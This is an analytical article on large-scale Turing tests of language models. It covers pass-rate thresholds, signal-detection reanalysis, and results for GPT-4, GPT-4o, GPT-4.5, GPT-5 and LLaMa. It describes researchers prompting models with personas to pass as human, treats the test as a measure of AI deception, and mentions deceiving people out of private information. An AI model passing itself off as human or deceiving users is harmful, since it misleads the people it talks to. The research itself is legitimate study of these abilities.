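# Large-scale Turing tests of language models and what their pass rates say about social skill and influence

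## What is a Turing test study, and what does its pass rate measure?

A Turing test is an experiment in which a person exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and then says whether that partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the idea in 1950. Machines did badly for decades. At the end of the twentieth century, the programs entered in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, were still easy to identify with simple questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. Since 2023, researchers have run Turing tests of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with thousands of participants. The participants judged some models to be human about as often as they did real people, or more often.

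Some readers take these results as evidence that models have social skill, and others take them as a warning that machines could sway people without being noticed. Both interpretations depend on a single percentage, the pass rate, so evaluating them requires knowing how researchers obtain it and what raises or lowers it.

### The imitation game and its two modern formats

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether, if a machine takes the man's part, the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

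Most modern studies replace the man and woman in Turing's original game with a machine and a human. The person asking the questions is called the judge (or, in many papers, the "interrogator"), and a hidden partner, human or machine, is called a witness.

In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine (the witnesses) at the same time and decides which one is the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, put the two conversations side by side on a split screen. The judge writes first, neither witness can see the other's conversation, and after five minutes the judge has to choose. Each witness's task is to convince the judge that they are the human. The model receives this task in a prompt, a set of written instructions given before the conversation starts. A persona prompt also gives the model a character, a manner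 of writing and limits on its knowledge. The software briefly delays each of the model's messages because no person types a reply instantly.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing described something close to this in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), in which a jury questions hidden players, who are sometimes real men. The two-party test is easier to run because no human witness has to be online when the judge talks to a machine. The result also does not depend on how humanlike a competing human witness seems. But the judge has only a general idea of how people write to compare the machine with, and does not know how many of the witnesses are machines.

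In a two-party test, the pass rate is the share of games in which judges call a given kind of witness human. Real people also serve as witnesses, and their pass rate, the human baseline, can be well below 100%. In the two-party test reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges called 67% of the human witnesses human. The researchers expect judges to mistake humans for machines more often as people come to think more highly of AI. In a three-party test, the score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. The judge has to pick one of the two witnesses, so their win rates add up to 100%, and blind guessing gives each of them 50%.

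### Three thresholds

Researchers and journalists have used 30%, 50% and the human baseline as the mark that a machine must reach.

The 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction that by around the year 2000, machines would play so well that an average interrogator, given five minutes, would identify the witnesses correctly at most 70% of the time. The machine would therefore win at least 30% of the time. Some accounts treat this prediction as the test's scoring rule, and in 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman became famous for "passing" when it fooled 33% of the judges at a competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the prediction from the test and treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable. Turing's later remarks fit that reading. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out that in a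 1952 broadcast he put success with no questions barred "at least 100 years" away, which would be odd if a 30% score after five minutes already counted as success. In the same broadcast he asked only that a machine take in a "considerable proportion" of the jury, without giving a number.

The usual argument for 50% is that a judge who cannot tell the witnesses apart will be right half the time. This argument is sound for a three-party test, but for a two-party test it also assumes that judges who are guessing say "human" in half of their games, which the rules don't require.

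Parity with human witnesses means that judges call the machine human as often as they call real people human. In a three-party test, this equals a 50% win rate, because the machine's share and the human's share add up to 100%. In a two-party test, parity can be much harder to reach than 50%. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, call parity the more stringent standard but add that it may be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while the human witnesses need only be honest. Turing's original comparison avoids this problem because the man who pretends to be a woman also has to deceive the interrogator. Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, reads the man–woman game as part of the scoring, so that the machine does well if interrogators misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment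 with both the man–woman game and the machine game, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4-Turbo did not pass.

### Telling machines from people, and readiness to say "human"

A two-party pass rate depends both on how well judges can tell humans from machines and on how readily they say "human" in general. Suppose that a judge ignores the conversations and calls a random 30% of all witnesses human. The machine's pass rate is then 30%, so it fails by the 50% threshold, even though human witnesses also get 30% and the machine is therefore indistinguishable from a person. With a more trusting judge who calls a random 80% of witnesses human, the same machine's pass rate would be 80%.

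According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing feared that jurors in the jury version of the game might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Players in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study, a public online game, showed a milder bias towards answering "AI". The researchers suspected that players assumed few humans were online, or strongly disliked being deceived. They discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the judge had met a machine in each of the previous three games and had probably come to expect another.

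Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separately measures how well a judge can tell human and machine witnesses apart and how ready the judge is to say "human". Its basic model treats the judge's impression of how human a witness seemed as a number. Impressions of human witnesses form one bell curve and impressions of the machine form another, with the same spread. The judge says "human" when an impression is above a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the judge's ability to tell the witnesses apart. The cut-off measures the judge's readiness to say "human". *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this model for people who work with automated classifiers, and in both settings a d′ of zero means no ability to distinguish.

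Only the two pass rates are needed to find d′. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In the 2024 study judges called OpenAI's GPT-4 human in 54% of games, against 67% for real people, which gives:

d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) ≈ 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34

The centre of the human curve is 0.44 standard deviations above the cut-off, and GPT-4's is 0.10 above it. The difference between the two centres, 0.34 standard deviations, doesn't depend on where the cut-off is.

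The same number also gives a prediction for a three-party test, in which the judge has two impressions at once and picks the higher. The difference between two independent impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns positions back into percentages. Here that is Φ(0.24), or about 60%, so GPT-4's predicted win rate is near 40%, noticeably worse than its 54% pass rate suggests.

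The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Only the GPT-4 row uses figures from an experiment, and the win rates in every row are the model's predictions.

| Case | Humans called human | Machine called human | d′ | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the 2024 study | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | 40% |
| Equally able but more suspicious judges | 50% | 37% | 0.34 | 40% |
| Equally able but more trusting judges | 80% | 69% | 0.34 | 40% |
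| Same machine pass rate, higher human baseline | 90% | 54% | 1.18 | 20% |
| Judge who says "human" at random 30% of the time | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50% |

Judges of equal ability can thus give a machine a pass rate of 37% or 69%, and a pass rate of 54% can belong to a machine that judges rarely detect or to one they would pick out four times in five. A pass rate is close to uninterpretable without the human baseline. The 30% threshold also does not carry over from three-party to two-party tests. Turing's forecast was about a three-party game, where 70% correct identification corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74. With a human baseline of 67%, a machine that just fulfilled the forecast would have a two-party pass rate of about 38%.

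This illustration rests on assumptions that may fail. Judges in a three-party test can ask both witnesses the same question and compare the answers, which may make them better than the model predicts. Pooling strict and lenient judges also produces a d′ lower than the typical judge's own. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working with AI and human teammates, therefore includes a separate d′ for each participant to check whether a near-chance average hid some good detectors. The 2024 study could not do this because each judge played only one game.

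Human judges in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reached a d′ of 1.36 and 1.10 in two tasks with responses from people and from GPT-4, and showed no systematic bias towards either verdict. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) uses a cruder correction that doesn't require bell curves. It averages the share of humans and the share of machines that judges identify correctly, so 50% means no detection. By this measure, the random judge scores 50% and the judges in the GPT-4 example score 56.5%.

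### A pass as a failure to find a difference

When researchers report that a model passed at 50%, they usually mean that its score did not differ significantly from 50%. Good imitation can produce this result, but so can judges who click at random, a witness who never replies, or a small sample. For example, if judges call a model human in 7 out of 20 games (35%), the result does not differ significantly from 50%. The same rate over 200 games does.

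To check that judges are not simply guessing, researchers add a machine that attentive judges should catch. They usually use ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in what the user types and answers from templates. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing only if ELIZA scored significantly below 50% and GPT-4 did not. ELIZA's pass rate was 22%, with a plausible range of 15% to 31%, so the judges were not simply guessing, and the experiment was large enough to show that they could identify at least one machine.

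ELIZA, though, is very easy to identify as a machine. Against a human baseline of 67%, its 22% pass rate gives a d′ of about 1.21, more than three times GPT-4's. A study with ample power to detect a gap that large can still miss a small one. The range around GPT-4's score, 44% to 63%, is more informative than the word "passed" because it includes rates slightly below 50%, at which judges would catch the model more often than not. The human witnesses had a significantly higher pass rate than GPT-4, so GPT-4 did not reach parity with humans even though it met the 50% threshold on the same data.

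A stricter rule would require the machine to score significantly above 50%. This would be evidence of a difference rather than a failure to detect one, and Jones and Bergen report such a result for one model in their 2026 three-party study. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform humans, so 50% is the best possible score. The objection has some merit, because judges who pick the machine as the human in 70% of three-party games have noticed a difference between the witnesses and misread it. For anyone worried about deception, that result is worse than a score of 50%, but it does not make the machine indistinguishable from a human.

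### Identification, influence and social skill

All the designs described so far are identification tests, in which a judge decides whether the partner is human or machine. An influence test measures a change in what people believe, choose or do, compared with a control group that did not get the same treatment. The two overlap because a machine that fools a judge has given them a false belief, which is why Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive. But that belief is only about whether the partner is human. A model playing a bored teenager might pass without changing the judge's views on anything else, while a chatbot that says it is a machine would have a pass rate near zero but might still persuade someone to change their vote.

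From here on, social skill means the ability to read another person, adapt to them and reach a goal through the interaction. A witness in a Turing test aims to be taken for human. It could do this by reading the judge closely or by using one fixed writing style that happens to suit most judges, and the pass rate would be the same either way.

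## How often did models pass in online games and one-to-one tests?

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published three two-party studies of language models: an online guessing game with a mass audience, a smaller public game with stricter rules, and a controlled experiment. The reported machine pass rates rose from about 40% in the first study to 77% in a follow-up to the controlled experiment. The judges, time limits and instructions to the models also changed, so better models can explain only part of the rise.

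### A two-minute guessing game with 1.5 million players

In 2023 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, released a game in which strangers chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the game's first month, when more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses. Players took turns writing messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each, so each side usually sent four or five.

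The bots ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2, and each played a character. One was a sassy production worker from Rio de Janeiro, and another was Moses, looking for company on the way to the promised land. The designers gave bots local news and weather, slowed their replies to human typing speed, and programmed some of them to leave the chat if a player was offensive.

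Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They recognised 73% of their human partners and 60% of the bots, so the bots' pass rate was 40%. Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast of at most 70%, but Turing was forecasting a three-party game. The 68% is also an average over two tasks of different difficulty, so it depends on how often players met each kind of partner. (The three percentages imply that bots were the partner in roughly 31% to 46% of guesses.) Under the bell-curve model, pass rates of 73% for humans and 40% for bots give a d′ of about 0.87, and a judge with that ability would pick the right witness in a three-party test about 73% of the time. By that estimate the bots fell slightly short of the forecast, even though they had to pass as human for only two minutes instead of five.

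With 10 million guesses, chance error is negligible, but the design raises doubts. When two people chatted, each was judging the other, so both had to spend part of the two minutes proving that they were human. Jones and Bergen cite this as one reason for caution, and add that 20-second turns were too short for complex questions. They also point out that the game had no baseline machine such as ELIZA. Still, the gap between 73% and 40% shows that players as a group were not guessing at random.

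Some players pretended to be bots for fun. AI21 had tried to avoid encouraging this by not telling players what their partner had guessed, yet variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, partners still correctly identified 75.3% of the people who used such phrases, slightly more than the average for all human players. The habit probably distorted the bots' score more than the humans', because players often took a bot's nonsensical message for a person doing a bad impression of a bot.

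Jannai and colleagues report a single 40% pass rate for all their bots, combining every model and character, so the rate can't be attributed to any particular system. People in a quick anonymous chat miss about two bots in five, even when they know that bots are present and are trying to spot them.

### Five minutes, fixed roles and 45 machine witnesses

The public game that Jones and Bergen put online later in 2023 fixed several of these problems. Each player was either a judge or a witness, not both. Chats could last up to five minutes, with up to 300 characters per message. The witnesses included ELIZA. The researchers also made players wait about as long for a machine as for a human partner, so that the wait didn't reveal which one they had.

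The study used 45 language-model witnesses. Each combined a model (GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5), a prompt, and a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. In all, 1,979 people took part, and the analysis covered 4,730 of their games. The best GPT-4 set-up passed in 49.7% of its 855 games, compared with 66% for human witnesses. The worst GPT-4 set-up passed in only 6%, mostly because of its prompt.

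ELIZA scored 22%, while the best GPT-3.5 set-up reached 20%. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA benefited from lacking the wordy helpfulness that people associate with modern chatbots, and some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI. The same kind of error helped AI21's malfunctioning bots. ELIZA is therefore a less reliable check than it seems, since part of its score comes from judges who noticed that something was wrong and concluded that they were talking to a human.

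Before each machine game, the software drew a random number for each of the 45 witnesses from a distribution based on that witness's wins and losses so far, weighted by how confident the judges had been. It then used the witness with the highest number, so successful witnesses came up more and more often and unsuccessful ones almost disappeared. This method is efficient for finding a prompt that works but poor for measuring all 45 witnesses. One GPT-3.5 witness played only 21 games, and a witness that lost its first few games through bad luck had little chance to recover. The low scores are therefore imprecise and probably also too low.

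The top score has the opposite weakness, because the best of 45 candidates has usually had some luck. But luck cannot have counted for much over 855 games, where sampling error alone puts the pass rate between about 46% and 53%. Searching for better prompts did change the headline result. In the first version of the paper, from October 2023, Jones and Bergen gave the best GPT-4 prompt a pass rate of 41% and concluded that it fell short of chance. In the version published at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, they reported 49.7% for a light edit of a prompt that had scored 39%.

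Uneven attendance also left too few human witnesses. The researchers discarded games that followed three machines in a row and 11 in which the judge knew the human witness personally, but humans were still the witnesses in only 793 of the remaining 4,730 games, about one in six. A player who always answered "AI" would have been right 83% of the time. Jones and Bergen think players who expected a machine may have lowered the pass rates of all witnesses, human and machine.

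The best GPT-4 set-up also faced less experienced judges than the human witnesses did. The judge was playing for the first time in 709 of the set-up's 855 games, but in only 308 of the 793 games with human witnesses. Players got better at the task with practice, so the set-up had judges who were easier to fool. In judges' first games alone, it passed 51% of the time and humans passed 63%. That narrows the gap from 16 points to 12, which is still far too large to be due to chance.

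The players were volunteers recruited through social media, so they do not represent the general population, and they had no financial incentive to take the game seriously. As in AI21's game, some human witnesses posed as machines, which lowers the human baseline. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that they may have underestimated people and overestimated the models for this reason.

In the public game, Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 one of AI21's published prompts. It passed in 21% of 43 games, about half the average rate in AI21's own game. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The adaptive selection may also have lowered the score, which was 32% in judges' first games. All these figures are still below 40%, which fits the suspicion that AI21's two-minute chats with no fixed roles were an easier test for a machine.

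### A preregistered experiment with paid judges

Jones and Bergen then ran a stricter test of the winning prompt from the public game. They adapted the prompt slightly and tried it on people who had never used their site. They preregistered this experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data.

The researchers recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and assigned them at random to five groups. One group served as human witnesses. The other four were judges, who questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human, depending on their group. Everyone played a single game, so no judge could improve with practice or work out how common the machines were. After exclusions, there were 100 or 101 games for each kind of witness. The assignment was not quite random, because the software gave the judge a machine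 if no human witness became available in time.

GPT-3.5 passed in 50% of its games, close to GPT-4's 54% and far above ELIZA's 22%, while human witnesses passed in 67%. The researchers settled on the prompt beforehand, so GPT-4's score was not inflated by picking the best of many candidates. The score is also close to the earlier 49.7%, which suggests that the result from the public game was not simply due to a lucky set-up. Judges who called GPT-4 human were fairly sure, with an average confidence of 73%.

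Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5, but they found no significant difference. That is weak evidence that the two models were equally good, because an experiment of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. To detect a true gap of four points, they would have needed roughly 2,400 games per model.

In the public game, GPT-3.5 had passed in only 14% of 28 games with nearly the same prompt. Even with so small a sample, the rise to 50% is too big to be chance alone. The two groups of judges seem to have behaved much alike, since ELIZA scored 22% in both studies and human witnesses scored 66% and then 67%. More likely explanations are the edits to the prompt, a probably newer version of GPT-3.5, and the adaptive selection, which may have dropped GPT-3.5 after an unlucky start. Jones and Bergen did not test these separately. Whatever the cause,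 GPT-3.5 has no single pass rate, even with one persona and one research group.

### GPT-4o and the 77% result

Jones and Bergen published the experiment in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor as new co-authors. This version added a replication with undergraduate students, which used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the same persona prompt. GPT-4o's pass rate was 77%, compared with 71% for human witnesses. Jones and Bergen cite the 77% figure in their 2026 paper on the three-party test.

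The 2024 preprint presented the GPT-4 result as the first robust demonstration that any artificial system passes an interactive two-party test. The published abstract qualifies that claim with "on some interpretations", which is sensible because GPT-4 remained below the human baseline.

*Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, reused the replication's transcripts and gives more detail about its design. The 111 students took part for course credit and played 616 games, 395 of them with machines. The machines were ELIZA and GPT-4o with nine different prompts. Judges were right in 60% of the machine games, so the machines as a group passed 40% of the time, the same rate as AI21's bots two years earlier. The 77% pass rate is for GPT-4o with one prompt. That prompt had won the 2023 game, so the researchers did not choose it after seeing how the students voted.

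GPT-4o's 77% pass rate was six points above that of the human witnesses, but this doesn't establish that it outperformed them. No student met the same machine witness twice, so GPT-4o played at most 111 games. With 221 human games to compare, the six-point difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, well within the range of chance. The pass rate is, however, too far above 50% to be explained by chance. The safest reading is that GPT-4o passed about as often as people did among these students, which neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had done in the earlier studies.

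It is unclear how much of the rise from GPT-4's 54% to GPT-4o's 77% comes from the newer model, because the judges also changed. The students who judged GPT-4o seem to have been slightly more willing to call any witness human, since they called human witnesses human 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier judges. Correcting for this in the bell-curve model lowers GPT-4o's score to about 73%. The remaining 19-point rise could come from a better model or from judges who were worse at telling humans from models. The students did not judge GPT-4, so there is no way to separate these explanations using the data.

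The table puts the main results on a common scale. Only the pass rates come from the studies; the d′ values and predicted three-party win rates are calculated from them using the bell-curve model.

| Study | Machine | Machine called human | Humans called human | d′ | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21's game, 2 minutes | All bots together | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 27% |
| Public game, 5 minutes | Best GPT-4 set-up | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 38% |
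| Public game, 5 minutes | Best GPT-3.5 set-up | 20% | 66% | 1.25 | 19% |
| Prolific experiment, 5 minutes | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 40% |
| Prolific experiment, 5 minutes | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | 38% |
| Student replication, 5 minutes | GPT-4o with persona | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 55% |

GPT-4 did only slightly better against Prolific judges than against volunteers in the public game, after adjusting for the human baselines. GPT-4o's d′ is negative because the students judged it to be human more often than they did real people, but the data are also consistent with a true value of zero.

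The last column is the least certain, because nobody in these studies saw a human and a machine side by side. A student who found GPT-4o convincing on its own might have changed their mind if they had been talking to a real person at the same time. Jones and Bergen argue that a model that does well in a two-party test may be easy to mistake for a human, whereas a model that wins half of its three-party games is indistinguishable from one.

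## Can judges tell a model from a person when they talk to both at once?

In a three-party test, the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. Jones and Bergen ran three such experiments with a total of 489 participants. They released the first two as a preprint in March 2025 and published all three in PNAS in May 2026. When the models had a persona prompt, judges were no better than chance at identifying the person, and against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 they were much worse than chance. In other three-party tests, with older or smaller models, judges identified the machine in up to 97% of games.

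### How a round worked

The first two experiments used the same five-minute game. One had 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit, and the other had 158 paid workers from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds in random order, four as a judge and four as a human witness. For each round, the software matched two people who were online, made one of them the judge and added a machine witness.

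Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the judge knew one of the two witnesses on the split screen was a human and the other an AI. The judge therefore didn't have to guess how common machines were. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the delay before each machine reply depended on the lengths of the previous message and the reply.

Judges could give their verdict before the five minutes were up. They then rated their confidence on a slider from "total guess" to 100% and typed a reason for their verdict. They did not find out after a round whether they had been right. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical judge sent each witness about four messages.

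The experiments used six machine witnesses. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played both with and without a persona prompt, which described an introverted young person who uses slang. The other two were GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5, LLaMa and the persona after a pilot study of seven models and five prompts. They then collected new games for the main experiments, so chance success in the pilot did not inflate the results.

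Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona once, LLaMa with the persona once, one of the two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. A few gullible judges could not decide the result, because each gave at most one verdict on each model with the persona.

### Win rates in the five-minute games

After exclusions there were 1,023 games, 447 with undergraduates and 576 with Prolific workers. The table shows how many games each machine won.

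| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
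| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it over the human witness as the real person almost three times out of four. Allowing for sampling error, the rate is between about 67% and 78%.

LLaMa's overall 56% is harder to interpret because it averages two different results. LLaMa won about two thirds of its games on Prolific but lost slightly more than half among the undergraduates, a gap too large to be due to chance. All six machines did better on Prolific, so the workers there seem to have been worse judges. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could draw on shared knowledge, such as campus slang and lunch spots.

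ELIZA's score provides a rough check on the bell-curve model. Based on the pass rates in Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, the model predicts that ELIZA would win about 20% of three-party games. It won 23%, well within sampling error, so talking to a person at the same time does not seem to have helped judges much.

### "Not below chance" and "above chance"

Jones and Bergen applied two statistical tests to these counts. Under the first, which comes from their 2024 study, a machine passes if ELIZA scores significantly below 50% and the machine does not. ELIZA scored significantly below 50% in both groups and neither persona witness did in either group, so both persona witnesses passed.

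LLaMa's result among the undergraduates shows how lenient this test can be. In 108 games with judges who guess, a machine wins 54 on average and wins 45 or fewer only about one time in twenty. LLaMa won 49, so it passed, but four or five fewer wins would have meant failure. If undergraduates could really pick the human in 55% of such games, an experiment of this size would miss it about three times in four. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this result, although the test statistic beside it, z = −0.96, corresponds to about 0.17. Neither value is significant.)

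By the same test, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also passed on Prolific without a persona, though each played few games. GPT-4.5 won 42% of 76 games, and LLaMa won 47% of 70. Both clearly failed among the undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen do not count the Prolific results as robust passes.

To pass the second, stricter test, a machine had to win significantly more than half of its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups, and LLaMa with the persona did so only in the Prolific group. The evidence is therefore much stronger for GPT-4.5 than for LLaMa, although Jones and Bergen say both passed.

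*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticises the experiment because participants switched between judge and witness, received no bonus for a correct verdict, and became worse at detecting the machine over successive rounds. Nearly a quarter of verdicts in games with ELIZA were also wrong, which suggests that the set-up was at fault. The PNAS paper reports that the number of games played had a significant effect only for the Prolific judges, so the decline over rounds cannot explain GPT-4.5's 69% pass rate among the undergraduates.

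Careless judging cannot explain GPT-4.5's score either. Suppose that every vote for ELIZA came from a judge who was clicking at random. Such judges would pick ELIZA half the time, so its 23% win rate would mean that about 47% of all verdicts were random. Random verdicts pull every machine's win rate towards 50%, so removing them would raise GPT-4.5's from 73% to about 93%. A similar correction would lower LLaMa's win rate among the undergraduates from 45% to 43%. Judges probably guessed less often than this, since some gave a reason for picking ELIZA, such as that an AI would not be so rude.

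### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Four messages give a judge little chance to question a witness. For the third experiment, Jones and Bergen tripled the time limit to 15 minutes and no longer let judges finish early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games. Each person judged two games instead of four. The median conversation had 22 messages, so judges typically sent each witness about 11. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used its newer model, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt.

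GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59.3%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (55.6%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8%). Both language models passed the "not below chance" test. GPT-5's score was also above chance, but only just (p = 0.023, or 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests). LLaMa's was not significantly above chance.

GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific, but the model changed along with the time limit, so the extra minutes may not explain the drop. LLaMa and ELIZA are a fairer comparison because Prolific participants judged each of them at both time limits. In the longer games, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance on its own, but a combined test of the two gives a p-value of about 0.03. The longer conversations probably helped judges somewhat, although the two experiments also differed in their participants and number of rounds.

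The five-minute games give mixed evidence on whether more time helps judges. In longer games, judges were correct more often against LLaMa but less often against ELIZA, and game length had no significant relationship with accuracy overall. Judges could end these games when they liked, so a game may have run long because the judge was unsure. In the 15-minute experiment, where every game lasted equally long, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy.

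These results suggest that the models didn't pass only because judges were rushed. LLaMa's score in the 15-minute games was between about 48% and 63%, allowing for the margin of error. Even at the low end, judges would have picked the human in only 52% of games, despite having three times as long.

The tests do not cover conversations that last for hours or resume over several days. Jones and Bergen suggest that testing such conversations would better show whether a model could keep up a long deception, such as tricking someone into handing over private information. They also did not recruit experts, pay judges for correct answers or let them practise with feedback, any of which might improve detection.

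*A Rigorous Turing Test* objects to any fixed time limit, because a machine can use up the time with long answers and people under time pressure may ask simpler questions. The 300-character limit restricts how long a machine can make its answers, but the effect of time pressure on questions is harder to rule out unless judges can decide when they have heard enough.

### Tests in which judges caught the machine

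In the experiment in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, judges decided which of two conversations was with a computer. It took place in a laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with the judge and the human witness in different rooms. The judge used a separate laptop for each conversation and gave the verdict by labelling one "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Before the game, everyone practised with the chat program and answered a question to check that they understood their role.

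Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%). In the benchmark man–woman game, different judges were right in only 16 of 37 games (43%). One sentence in the results swaps these two figures, but the rest of the analysis makes clear which is which. The men misled judges in 57% of games and GPT-4-Turbo in 3%, so the model clearly failed by Turing's original comparison.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and judges identified the machine in nine. If they were guessing, the chance of nine or more correct verdicts would be about 1%. This is good evidence that judges could detect ChatGPT-4, but ten tests are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, which includes the 78% at which Jones and Bergen's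 judges detected GPT-4o without a persona.

Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test, partly because ten trials are weak evidence. *A Rigorous Turing Test* adds that the published account leaves unclear whether judges talked to both witnesses at once or to one after the other. If the conversations were consecutive, judges could not have compared the witnesses' answers as they came in.

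The experiment in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* was meant to fix the weaknesses the paper identifies. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the stricter version, the judge had two chats side by side for five minutes. Each participant kept one role and took a short quiz on the instructions. The judge and the human witness each earned an extra $0.50 if the judge was right. In the simpler version, the judge chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine.

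With instructions to behave like a person, the model fooled 23 of 41 judges in the simple version but only 9 of 31 in the strict one. Without those instructions, it fooled 13 of 41 in the simple version and 2 of 29 in the strict one. The drop seems to strongly support stricter tests, though the two versions differed in too many ways to attribute it to any single feature.

The two versions are also hard to compare because the single chat had no human baseline. If these judges would have called 80% of real people human, the bell-curve model predicts that the same detection ability would give 69% correct verdicts with two chats, and the observed figure was 71%. The stricter version may therefore not have made judges any better at detection.

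The study also used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 405 billion in the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested. With the human-like instructions, it won 29% of the strict games, not far above ELIZA's 23% in the PNAS experiments. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about whether a bonus or a quiz would have helped judges detect GPT-4.5.

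### The Turing Game, where two humans look for one chatbot

Michal Lewandowski and colleagues changed the roles more radically in the Turing Game, which they describe in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Two humans and a chatbot share one conversation with no time limit, and each human has to work out which of the other two is the machine. The humans win only if both are right, so they have a reason to help each other, much as the woman in Turing's original game helps the interrogator.

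Humans won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss. A win required both players to be right, which would happen only 25% of the time if they guessed independently at random, so the result is further from chance than it seems. Individual players were right in 76% to 88% of these games, depending on how often both players in a losing pair were wrong.

Many games did not end this way, however. Humans surrendered in about a quarter of all games. Counting every game, humans won 48% and the machines won 15%. If players tended to give up when they were stuck, the 76% overstates how well people detect the bots.

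The players' success rate rose with time and levelled off at roughly 80% after about three minutes. Over half of the games lasted longer than that, some up to 25 minutes. Players chose when to vote, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it gives no sign that the bots became much easier to catch in long conversations.

A chatbot also has a harder task in a group than in a private chat, because it has to decide when to speak and whom to answer. One bot had instructions to pose as James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan with a slightly teenage writing style, and to reply only when a human would. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models could not yet take part in group discussions at a human level. Their results come from three bots, and most of the players were in Austria.

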